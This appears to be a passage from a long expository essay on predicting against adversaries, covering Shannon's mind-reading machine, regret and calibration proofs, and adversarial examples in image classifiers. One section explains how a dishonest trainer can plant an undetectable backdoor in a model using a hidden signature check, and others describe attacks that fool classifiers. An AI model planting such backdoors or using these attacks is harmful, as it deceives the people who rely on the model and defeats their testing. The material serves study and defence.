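| 7 | No record | Heads, at random | Tails (a change) | Opponent |
| 13 | Changed once | Heads, at random | Heads (a change) | Machine |
| 20 | Changed, changed | Heads, expecting a change | Tails (no change) | Opponent |
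| 24 | Changed, stayed | Tails, at random | Tails (no change) | Machine |
| 28 | Stayed, stayed | Tails, expecting no change | The printed game ends | |

By round 28 the machine has dropped its earlier expectation and adopted the opposite one. It needed only two observations to do so.

Hagelbarger and Shannon connected their machines through a third, which acted as umpire, and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, which Hagelbarger credited to its agility. In the 2020 simulation, Shannon's machine won an average of 55.8 out of 100 plays over ten matches. Hagelbarger's SEER led in three of them after 50 plays, when neither machine had collected much data, but Shannon's led in all ten by 200 plays. Breazu and colleagues then wrote a program that finds the longest stretch of recent play that has occurred before and predicts from what followed it. It won an average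 of 112.6 out of 200 plays against SEER and 113.7 against Shannon's machine. The two relay machines therefore missed much of what they did because they had too little memory, which was expensive in 1953.

### How people fare against such machines

Duane Bailey, who wrote a version that predicts mouse clicks, tells players that keeping its success rate below 50% is quite difficult. Breazu and colleagues report that their program usually beat people, but they don't give the scores because the results varied too much from person to person and the sample was too small. *Electronic mind reader* reports that its author beat an online version for a while before learning how it worked, partly by avoiding obvious patterns, and that computer-generated random numbers held the machine to roughly 50%. These impressions would not convince a skeptic, and neither would a single player's score.

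A more recent program offers better evidence. It combined statistical learning with cognitive hierarchy theory, which assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason ("he expects heads, so I'll play tails, but he may expect that too"). The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers. If it had had an even chance of winning each match, the probability of beating at least 27 would have been about 1 in 237,000.

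The idea behind the program appears in Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", in which a schoolboy wins all his classmates' marbles at an odd-or-even guessing game by judging how clever each opponent is. A simpleton who has just won with an even number switches to odd. A slightly cleverer boy thinks of switching, decides it is too obvious, and stays with even. Shannon mentioned the story in his memo and thought his machine was closer to the schoolboy's method than to game theory.

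People may also become more predictable as they play. In *Mind Reader*, a student project based on both machines, Satat noticed that players seemed to do better in their first game than in later ones. He suspected that they chose more randomly at first because they were less engaged, but he described the observation as statistically meaningless.

### Turning the rules against the machine

A player who knows Shannon's rules and can remember what is in the machine's memory will win three plays out of four. *Electronic mind reader* includes an analysis, apparently Shannon's own, that gives this ratio of 3 to 1 as the best possible result. The player should repeat a behavior twice and then change it just when the machine has come to expect it. In any one of the eight situations, the cycle looks like this:

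| Player's last two actions | Machine | Player's best action | Chance that the player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | Expects the player to stay | Change | 100% |
| Stay, change | Chooses at random | Change | 50% |
| Change, change | Expects the player to change | Stay | 100% |
| Change, stay | Chooses at random | Stay | 50% |

After the last row the cycle starts again. Half the plays are certain wins and half are even bets, so the player wins 75% of the time on average. The player has to keep a separate record for each of the eight situations. Doing this mentally is extremely difficult, according to the analysis, but a pocket computer could do it easily.

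When the player is certain to win, the player is an avoider, and the machine is safe only when it chooses at random. Rules with a longer memory can be easier to exploit. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, a later variant, counts without limit how often the player stays or changes in each situation, and predicts the more frequent action whenever it leads by at least two. If a player has stayed 20 more times than they have changed in some situation, they can switch to changing and win the next 19 plays there before the machine stops expecting them to stay. SEER limited its counter to 3, which prevented such a long delay in adapting.

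### What a coin can guarantee

An opponent who knows a deterministic predictor's rule and past inputs can make it wrong in every round, as the avoider argument shows. But if the predictor chooses each prediction by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent must commit to 0 or 1 without seeing the toss, the prediction is wrong with probability ½ whatever the opponent chooses. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is 5,000, and the actual number will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time.

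This guarantee holds as long as the opponent does not know the toss, regardless of the opponent's intelligence, computing power or knowledge of the method. Many programs generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can compute every toss. LiteratePrograms recommends setting the seed from the clock, in whole seconds. An opponent who knew to within a minute when the game started would have only about 60 seeds to try, and could identify the right one from a few dozen observed choices. The Bell Labs machines used rapidly rotating mechanical parts to make their random choices, which would have been much harder to reconstruct.

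No predictor can guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing against every opponent, because an opponent can also choose at random. Satat tested this by having the predictor play a computer that chose at random. The first side to reach 500 points would win, so the game could last at most 999 rounds. It lasted 997, and the predictor was wrong about half the time.

### Weighted voting

A predictor that only tosses coins cannot exploit an opponent's habits. A predictor can instead run several strategies at once and rely more on those that have done well. One strategy might predict that the opponent will repeat the last choice, another might predict a change, and a third might be Shannon's machine.

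The exponential weights method gives every strategy a weight of

*w<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>−*ηm<sub>i</sub>*</sup>,

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of errors strategy *i* has made so far and *η* sets how severely the method penalizes errors. In each round, the predictor picks a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. Suppose *η* is 0.5 and three strategies have made 2, 5 and 9 errors. Their weights are 0.368, 0.082 and 0.011, so the predictor follows them with probabilities of about 80%, 18% and 2%. If the first strategy predicts heads and the others predict tails, the predictor chooses heads 80% of the time. The opponent may know these probabilities but must not know the result of the draw.

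Regret is how much worse a predictor does over time than the best of a given set of fixed strategies. With *N* strategies and *T* rounds, a suitable choice of *η* keeps the expected regret to at most

√((*T*/2) ln *N*).

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. Let *m*\* be the number of errors the best strategy makes and *M* the predictor's expected number of errors.

1. Every weight starts at 1, so the total starts at *N*. At the end it is at least e<sup>−*ηm*\*</sup>, because the best strategy's weight alone is that large.
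2. If the predictor has probability *p* of being wrong in a round, strategies holding a share *p* of the total weight are wrong in that round. The total is therefore multiplied by 1 − *p* + *p*e<sup>−*η*</sup>, which is never more than e<sup>−*ηp* + *η*²/8</sup>.
3. After *T* rounds, the total is at most *N*e<sup>−*ηM* + *η*²*T*/8</sup>.
4. This upper limit can't be below the lower limit from step 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *M* ≤ *m*\* + (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.
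5. The last two terms are smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), and they then add up to √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

For 10,000 rounds and 10 strategies, the bound is about 107 extra errors. It grows slowly with the number of strategies, so 1,000 strategies would raise it only to about 186. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Over a million rounds with 10 strategies, it is about 1,073, or roughly one extra error per thousand predictions.

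The bound limits only the difference from the best strategy, so a predictor with low regret can still make a great many errors:

| Errors by the best of 10 strategies in 10,000 rounds | Most errors the predictor should expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 207 |
| 1,000 | 1,107 |
| 4,900 | 5,007 |

In the last row, the predictor may do no better than a coin flip, although its regret is the same as in the first row. If the engineer includes no strategy suited to the opponent, the guarantee still holds but is nearly useless.

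The guarantee is also weak over short games. Satat used this method, with somewhat different settings, to combine 26 predictors. Some looked for a preference for one key, some for repeated patterns, and others for reactions to winning and losing, as Shannon and Hagelbarger had. With 26 predictors and 100 rounds, the best choice of *η* gives a bound of about 13 extra errors. In the simulated 100-play matches, Shannon's machine finished 5.8 points above an even score against SEER, which is less than half that bound. The method may well do better than its bound, but the bound does not guarantee a win in a game of that length.

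The proof still works if the opponent chooses each move after seeing all the earlier predictions. But regret compares the predictor's score with what each strategy would have scored on the moves the opponent actually made, and the opponent might have moved differently if the predictor had followed another strategy. For example, a strategy that always predicts the same move could score well in hindsight only because the opponent wasn't responding to it.

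### Rules that an opponent can keep anyone from learning

The regret bound becomes infinite when there are infinitely many strategies. For data drawn at random, this often doesn't matter. One example is the set of rules that label a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold *t*, and 0 if it is below. A bank might suspect that a certain kind of payment is fraudulent above some amount, but not know the amount.

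Learning theorists measure the complexity of such a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single number either 0 or 1, but can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Yan (2026) notes in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* that a learner needs only a constant number of random examples to learn these rules to a given accuracy.

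After *n* labeled examples, the learner is unsure only about numbers between the largest example labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1. A new number can fall in that gap only if it is the closest to the threshold on its side among all *n* + 1 numbers. There is one such number on each side, so if all the numbers come independently from the same distribution, the chance that the new number falls in the gap is at most 2/(*n* + 1). After 199 examples, that chance is at most 1%, however many thresholds are possible.

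An opponent who chooses the examples can aim for the gap every time. Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 0 and 1:

| Number presented | Prediction | Label the opponent reveals | Threshold must now be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | Above 0.5 and at most 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.625 and at most 0.75 |

The predictor is wrong every time, even though some threshold always fits the labels. This reverses the roles in the binary search that an attacker can use to find a decision boundary. Each step halves the predictor's uncertainty about the threshold, but if the numbers can have unlimited decimal places, the uncertainty never reaches zero and the adversary can always force another mistake.

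The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the largest number *d* for which an opponent can prepare a tree of questions, where the next question depends on the previous label, so that every possible sequence of *d* labels fits at least one rule in the set. An opponent who sees each prediction can then force *d* errors on any deterministic predictor. If one of the rules is correct, the best deterministic predictor makes at most *d* errors.

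For 1,024 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 10, because each question can split the remaining thresholds in half and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A predictor that always gives the answer that is correct under most of the remaining thresholds makes at most 10 errors, because each error eliminates at least half of them. For thresholds with unlimited precision, the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

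Hiding the prediction doesn't solve this problem. The opponent can keep asking about the middle of the gap and choose each label with a fair coin, so any predictor has a 50% chance of being wrong each time. Over 10,000 rounds it makes 5,000 errors on average, while some threshold fits all 10,000 labels. The expected regret is therefore half the number of rounds. The opponent doesn't even need to react to the predictor, because it can toss all the coins and fix the whole sequence before the game starts. Yan calls this an oblivious adversary, as opposed to an adaptive adversary, which chooses each input after seeing earlier answers.

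Real data usually has limited precision, which reduces the number of errors an opponent can force. If payments run from $0 to $10,000 in whole cents, there are about a million possible thresholds, and an opponent can force only about 20 errors. This limit applies only if one threshold correctly separates fraud from legitimate payments throughout.

### Calibration against an opponent

A forecaster who gives probabilities can aim for a different guarantee, calibration, which means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A weather forecaster can be calibrated without ever saying for certain whether it will rain.

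In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid described weather that prevents this. It rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and this rule has the kind of jump that lets an avoider defeat every statistical forecast. Averaging over many days doesn't help, because it always rains on days with a forecast of 30% and never on days with a forecast of 80%. The example works against any deterministic forecaster, because an opponent who controls the weather could compute the forecast in advance and choose the weather based on it.

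Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, calls this remarkable because the forecaster makes no assumptions about the outcomes. An opponent who chooses the outcomes may know the forecaster's method but not the result of the random draw for the current prediction.

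A simple version of the idea uses a running total for each possible forecast. On a day when the forecaster announces 40%, rain adds 0.6 to the total for 40%, and a dry day subtracts 0.4. A positive total means it has rained more often than forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if all the totals stay small compared with the number of days, so a natural measure of failure is the sum of their squares.

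Suppose the total is +3 for forecasts of 40% and −1 for forecasts of 50%, with all the others at zero. The sum of squares is 10. If the forecaster is certain to announce 40%, the opponent can make it rain and raise the total for 40% to 3.6. If the forecaster is certain to announce 50%, a dry day is worse. But the forecaster can announce 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾:

| Forecast | Sum of squares if it rains | Sum of squares if it stays dry |
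|---|---|---|
| Certainly 40% | 13.96 | 7.76 |
| Certainly 50% | 9.25 | 11.25 |
| 40% with probability ¼, 50% with probability ¾ | 10.43 on average | 10.38 on average |

Because the forecaster chooses randomly, the opponent gains almost nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The forecaster can always find two neighboring forecasts whose totals have opposite signs, or a single forecast whose total is zero. The total for 0% can't be negative, since rain on such days can only add to it, and the total for 100% can't be positive, so the sign must change somewhere between them unless a total is zero. Over many days, the average miscalibration falls to about the distance between neighboring forecasts, and a finer list of forecasts reduces it further.

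The forecaster in this example looks at past errors and chooses the next forecast so that neither outcome can make them much worse, without ever estimating the chance of rain. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues call the general approach defensive forecasting, and Juan Carlos Perdomo and Benjamin Recht surveyed it in a 2025 tutorial, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*. It produces methods for both calibration and weighted voting.

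Defensive forecasting can even work without random choices if the test of calibration is less strict. In Oakes and Dawid's example, the weather changes abruptly at a forecast of 50%, so 49.9% and 50.1% lead to opposite results. A test that grouped nearly equal forecasts would combine the days with those two forecasts, and a forecaster who alternated between them would see rain on half the days and pass. This forecaster could publish each forecast in advance, whereas one who relies on a random draw can't, because an opponent who controls the weather would see the result before acting.

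Theorists still don't know how quickly a forecaster can become calibrated against the worst opponent. They usually measure the error by adding up the absolute values of the running totals after *T* days. Foster and Vohra's method keeps this sum to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, which for a million days is 10,000, or an average of one percentage point per day, ignoring constant factors. No one improved on that exponent for more than two decades. In *Breaking the T<sup>2/3</sup> Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, presented in 2025, Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues reduced it slightly. They also proved that no method can get the sum below about *T*<sup>0.544</sup>, or roughly 1,800 for a million days.

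### Passing a test without knowing anything

Calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has missed an obvious pattern. A more demanding test might expose such a forecaster.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a large class of tests can't reliably distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who doesn't. Suppose a test reaches a verdict in finite time and passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. As Drucker explains, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can then also pass at least 95% of the time.

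The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. It treats forecasting as a game in which one player chooses how the weather is generated and the other, the forecaster, tries to pass the test. If the forecaster knew the first player's choice, they could announce the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. Under suitable conditions, the theorem implies that a forecaster who may choose at random can do equally well without knowing that choice, so a single random method of forecasting passes at least 95% of the time however the weather is generated.

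Such a method can exist and still be hard to use. According to Drucker, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra found evidence in 2009 that passing some polynomial-time tests requires forecasts that no ignorant forecaster can compute in polynomial time. These tests may therefore still tell an expert from an impostor in practice. The simple calibration test doesn't, because an impostor can pass it by keeping running totals, which takes very little computation.

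### A single prediction at a time of the predictor's choosing

Low regret and calibration both concern averages over many predictions. Drucker asks what a predictor can do if only one prediction counts and the predictor can choose when to make it. His example is a frog that wants to cross a road. Crossing takes a minute, and a car that passes during that minute will kill the frog. The frog can watch the traffic for as long as it likes but can't see cars coming.

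Suppose at most one car will ever pass. If the frog plans to cross in the tenth minute unless it has already seen the car, an opponent who knows the plan can send the car in the tenth minute. Every other deterministic plan either has the same weakness or can leave the frog waiting forever. But if the frog picks one of the first 100 minutes at random, the opponent has at most a 1% chance of choosing the same minute.

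Drucker's main result covers much heavier traffic. If the proportion of minutes so far with a car keeps returning to 10% or less, or arbitrarily close to it, the frog can cross safely with a probability as close to 90% as it likes. 90% is also the best it could do if cars arrived independently with a 10% chance each minute. Roughly, the fewer cars the frog sees, the more likely it is to cross. It doesn't need to know how the traffic is generated, but the traffic must not react to the frog's random choices.

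Drucker also proves that a forecaster can make one accurate statement of the form "a share *p* of the next *N* days will be rainy" about any fixed sequence of weather. The forecaster chooses *p*, *N* and the day of the announcement. One way is to split a period of 2<sup>*k*</sup> days in half, then each half in half, and so on, which gives blocks of *k* different lengths. The forecaster picks a length at random and then a random block of that length, watches the first half of the block, and predicts the same share of rain for the second half.

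This works because the two halves of a block can differ greatly at only a minority of the *k* lengths. Each large difference uses up part of the sequence's total variation, which is limited when every day counts as either 0 or 1. The forecast's expected squared error is at most 1/*k*. Under this bound, guaranteeing an error below 10 percentage points with 90% probability requires *k* = 1,000, so the forecaster might have to wait up to 2<sup>1,000</sup> days.

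## Must a classifier have inputs that fool it?

The avoider argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can change only the input, because the correct label is already fixed. In principle, a classifier could correctly label every permitted version of every input, and for some problems such a classifier is easy to write down.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a classification problem in which each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Every point is at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, so the classes form two spheres, one inside the other. A rule that compares the distance with 1.15 is always right, and an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to change the rule's answer.

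The researchers then trained an ordinary neural network on 50 million of these points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they used gradient steps to search along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

### How rare errors can be close to most inputs

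The geometry is easiest to see with standard Gaussian inputs, where each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose each input has 3,072 numbers, as many as a 32-by-32-pixel color image, and a classifier errs with probability 0.001.

Suppose first that the classifier errs exactly when the first number is above 3.09, which happens with probability 0.001. Half of all inputs have a first number above 0, so an attacker can cause an error on any of them by raising that number by at most 3.09. The squares of the 3,072 numbers average 1, so a typical input has a length of about √3,072, or 55, and the attacker's change is less than 6% of that.

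Other arrangements of the errors are no better for the defender. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a region with a flat boundary, like this one, has the fewest inputs near it of any region with the same probability. If errors have probability *μ*, the share of inputs within distance *r* of an error is at least

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*) + *r*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below *z*. For *μ* = 0.001, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*μ*) is −3.09, so *r* = 3.09 gives Φ(0), or one half. At a distance of 5.42 the share is 99%.

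Making errors rarer increases the distance very slowly:

| Probability of an error | Half of all inputs are at least this close to an error | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 13% |

These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input does. With only two numbers per input, the typical length would be about 1.4, and a change of 3.09 would be more than twice that.

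Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar theorem for their spheres and compared it with 60 trained networks of three designs. At each error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the theorem allows. On this data set, better robustness therefore requires fewer errors. The theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors, such as the rule that measures distance.

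### Do real images fit the theorems?

The proof of the inequality assumes Gaussian inputs, but photographs are not Gaussian. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors, so real images occupy a tiny and irregular part of the space. Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to test whether this matters. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network that misclassified only 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its error rate alone therefore doesn't explain why its errors were so close.

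Real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but copies of one image with Gaussian noise added do, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues studied those copies in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a classifier err on 1% of copies of a 3,072-number image, at least half of the copies are within a distance of 0.23 of an image it gets wrong, while the noise typically moves the image by 5.54. For the five networks tested, the distances found were already close to the limit implied by their error rates, so those networks could hardly become more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors on them.

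This limit is proved for noisy copies of real photographs, provided that the noise doesn't change the right label. No such theorem covers the clean originals, but Ford and colleagues found that most distances for them were roughly what a flat decision boundary would produce.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth function turns a list of *d* Gaussian numbers into an image, as some image generators do, and that moving the list by a distance *r* changes the image by at most *Lr*. If no class covers more than half of the images, every classifier changes its answer within a distance of 2*L* for more than 80% of images. With *L* = 1 and *d* = 100, that is a change of at most 2 to an image with a typical length of 10.

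Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 color photographs in ten classes. For a quarter of the images, the limit was a change of 10% of the image's length. The corresponding figure for actual networks was about 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for one trained on attacked images, which is still 50 times below the limit. Even if the assumption holds, something else must account for most of the weakness. The assumption may also be wrong. They point out that if people are hard to fool with small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

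Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed only that the images in a class are not too concentrated. With every pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image is a point in a cube. Let *U* be the highest density of a class compared with an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube, the share of its images that are misclassified or within a distance *ε* of a different label is at least

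1 − *U*e<sup>−2*πε*²</sup>/(2*πε*).

If the class fills half of the cube evenly, *U* is 2, and more than 99.9% of its images are misclassified or within distance 1 of an image that the classifier labels differently. For comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 23 apart. If instead every value in the class stays within half of its possible range, *U* is 2<sup>3,072</sup>, and the formula gives nothing useful until *ε* is about 18, although two typical members of the class are only about 11 apart.

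The theorem also does not help much when the budget limits the change to each pixel value, as in most tests on images. Shafahi and colleagues constructed regions that nearly match their formula in this case, so a better proof would not make the theorem much stronger.

They also showed that the number of dimensions doesn't by itself determine how easily a classifier can be fooled. If every pixel in a digit becomes a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the image has four times as many pixel values, but both its length as a vector and the change needed to fool every classifier double. In their tests, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. They suspect that the variety of the images is what matters.

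The argument also extends to distributions other than the Gaussian and the cube. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that evasion is possible wherever the inputs are concentrated, meaning that almost all of them lie close to any region of moderate probability. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find the harmful changes in polynomial time for some such distributions. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so it is uncertain whether these theorems apply to them.

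Fawzi et al. and Shafahi et al. count every change in the classifier's answer, even when the right answer also changes. If two classes fill the two halves of a cube, most inputs lie close to the true border, and a perfect classifier should change its answer when an input crosses it. The theorems therefore don't imply that a classifier can be fooled unless we also assume that changes of that size leave the true label the same.

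If an attacker can change inputs enough to make the classes overlap, no classifier can classify every altered input correctly. Suppose all inputs in one class are 0, all those in the other are 1, and an attacker may move an input by 0.5. The attacker can turn both into 0.5, and any answer to that input is wrong for one of the classes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves limits that hold even for classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs.

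*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a competing account. If real data lie on a low-dimensional surface, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and many directions lead off the surface. This may explain part of the problem, but Gilmer and colleagues searched only the inner sphere, so the errors they found were on the data surface itself.

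A classifier can have inputs that fool it even before it is trained. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The theorem doesn't directly apply to trained networks, because their weights are no longer random.

### Features that predict well but are easy to change

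*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which an accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each mostly noise but correlate very slightly with the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their combined average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the combined average from around 0.03 times the label to around −0.03 times the label, and its sign is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only it is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

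A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy on ordinary data only by following the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The two conflict in about 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are nearly always right, and in about 95% of attacked inputs, where the weak features are nearly always wrong. The theorem implies that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of *δ* is right on at most a fraction 19*δ* of attacked inputs, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% of them right.

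In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues reported evidence of such features in real images. They altered training photographs slightly so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person the labels looked meaningless, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images. This shows that networks can use such patterns, but it doesn't prove that every accurate classifier of photographs has to.

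For real images, the conflict between accuracy and robustness has been observed but not proved. *RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack, for a stated perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 means that each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with standard models of the same or a related design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

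| Data set and budget | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

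A couple of robust models beat their standard counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The loss could also result from current training methods. Ford and colleagues observed that real networks may still be far from any hard limit, in which case a better method could improve robustness without lowering accuracy.

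### Too little data, or too little computation

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy. They studied a problem in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution around its own center. One example can be enough to learn a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs, but the number needed to withstand a change of fixed size to every feature grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the learning method.

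Weights learned from one example contain a lot of noise. The effects of this noise mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs but add up under attack. Averaging more examples removes some of the noise.

The sphere experiments show the same effect. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary was an ellipsoid,

*α*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub>² + *α*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *α*<sub>500</sub>*z*<sub>500</sub>² = 1,

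where the *z<sub>i</sub>* are the point's coordinates after a rotation. It is perfect if every *α<sub>i</sub>* lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With an unlimited supply of new examples, training reached this solution. With a million examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10<sup>−20</sup>.

On a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low offset each other. Suppose one coefficient is 1.2. A typical point on the inner sphere has a squared coordinate of about 1/500 in the corresponding direction, so the excess barely changes the sum. An attacker can move the point along the sphere until nearly all of its length lies in that direction. The sum is then about 1.2, and the network assigns the point to the wrong sphere.

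More data doesn't help if training optimizes the wrong objective. When the researchers started this network from a perfect solution, further training improved its average loss but introduced errors within 1,000 steps. A different method may also need less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of examples.

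Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a problem in which a simple linear classifier is easy to learn and accurate on ordinary inputs. A moderate number of examples also contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. But algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data, as many common training methods effectively do, would need exponentially many such averages to find it.

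This proves that a robust classifier can exist even when such methods can't find it. But the researchers designed the problem to be hard, so photographs may not present the same difficulty.

### Weaknesses that a trainer can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if a company hires someone else to train its model, a dishonest trainer can add a weakness that no efficient test will find.

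One of their methods uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with the matching public key. The trainer adds a signature check to an otherwise good classifier. For example, the altered classifier could treat the last bits of some color values as a message and the last bits of others as the message's signature, and give the wrong answer whenever the signature is valid. With the secret key, the trainer can then make almost any image fool the classifier by changing each color value by at most 1/255 of its range.

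Ordinary images practically never contain a valid signature. Testers who only send queries would therefore have to forge one to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Cryptographers generally assume that forging signatures is infeasible. If so, it is provably infeasible for these testers to find the weakness, however many attacks they try.

Testers who can read the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore showed how to hide the weakness in the random numbers that certain simple training methods use. Under more specific assumptions, even a tester with white-box access and the training data can't efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The two constructions mean that a model can pass every efficient test for robustness and still have an adversarial example near almost every input, though neither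 implies that an honestly trained model has to be fragile.

### Are larger models harder to fool?

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly, and 75.28% after an attack with a budget of 8/255. The best standard model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images. Amini and colleagues, who built the robust model, reported in *MeanSparse* (2024) that the same technique reached 62.12% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

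Some evidence suggests that larger models do better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average success rate of its attacks, in percent, fell with the number of parameters *x* roughly as

141.18 − 13.39 log<sub>10</sub> *x*.

By this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces attack success by about 13 percentage points. However, the average covers random perturbations, masks that hide parts of an image, and collections of corrupted or unusual pictures. None of these involves an attacker who computes the worst change for the specific model. The line would also reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

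Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size against attackers who do search. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, attacking each image with ten gradient steps before the network learned from it. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is

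*L* = *A*/*N<sup>α</sup>* + *B*/*D<sup>β</sup>* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and the other quantities are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. The last one stays.

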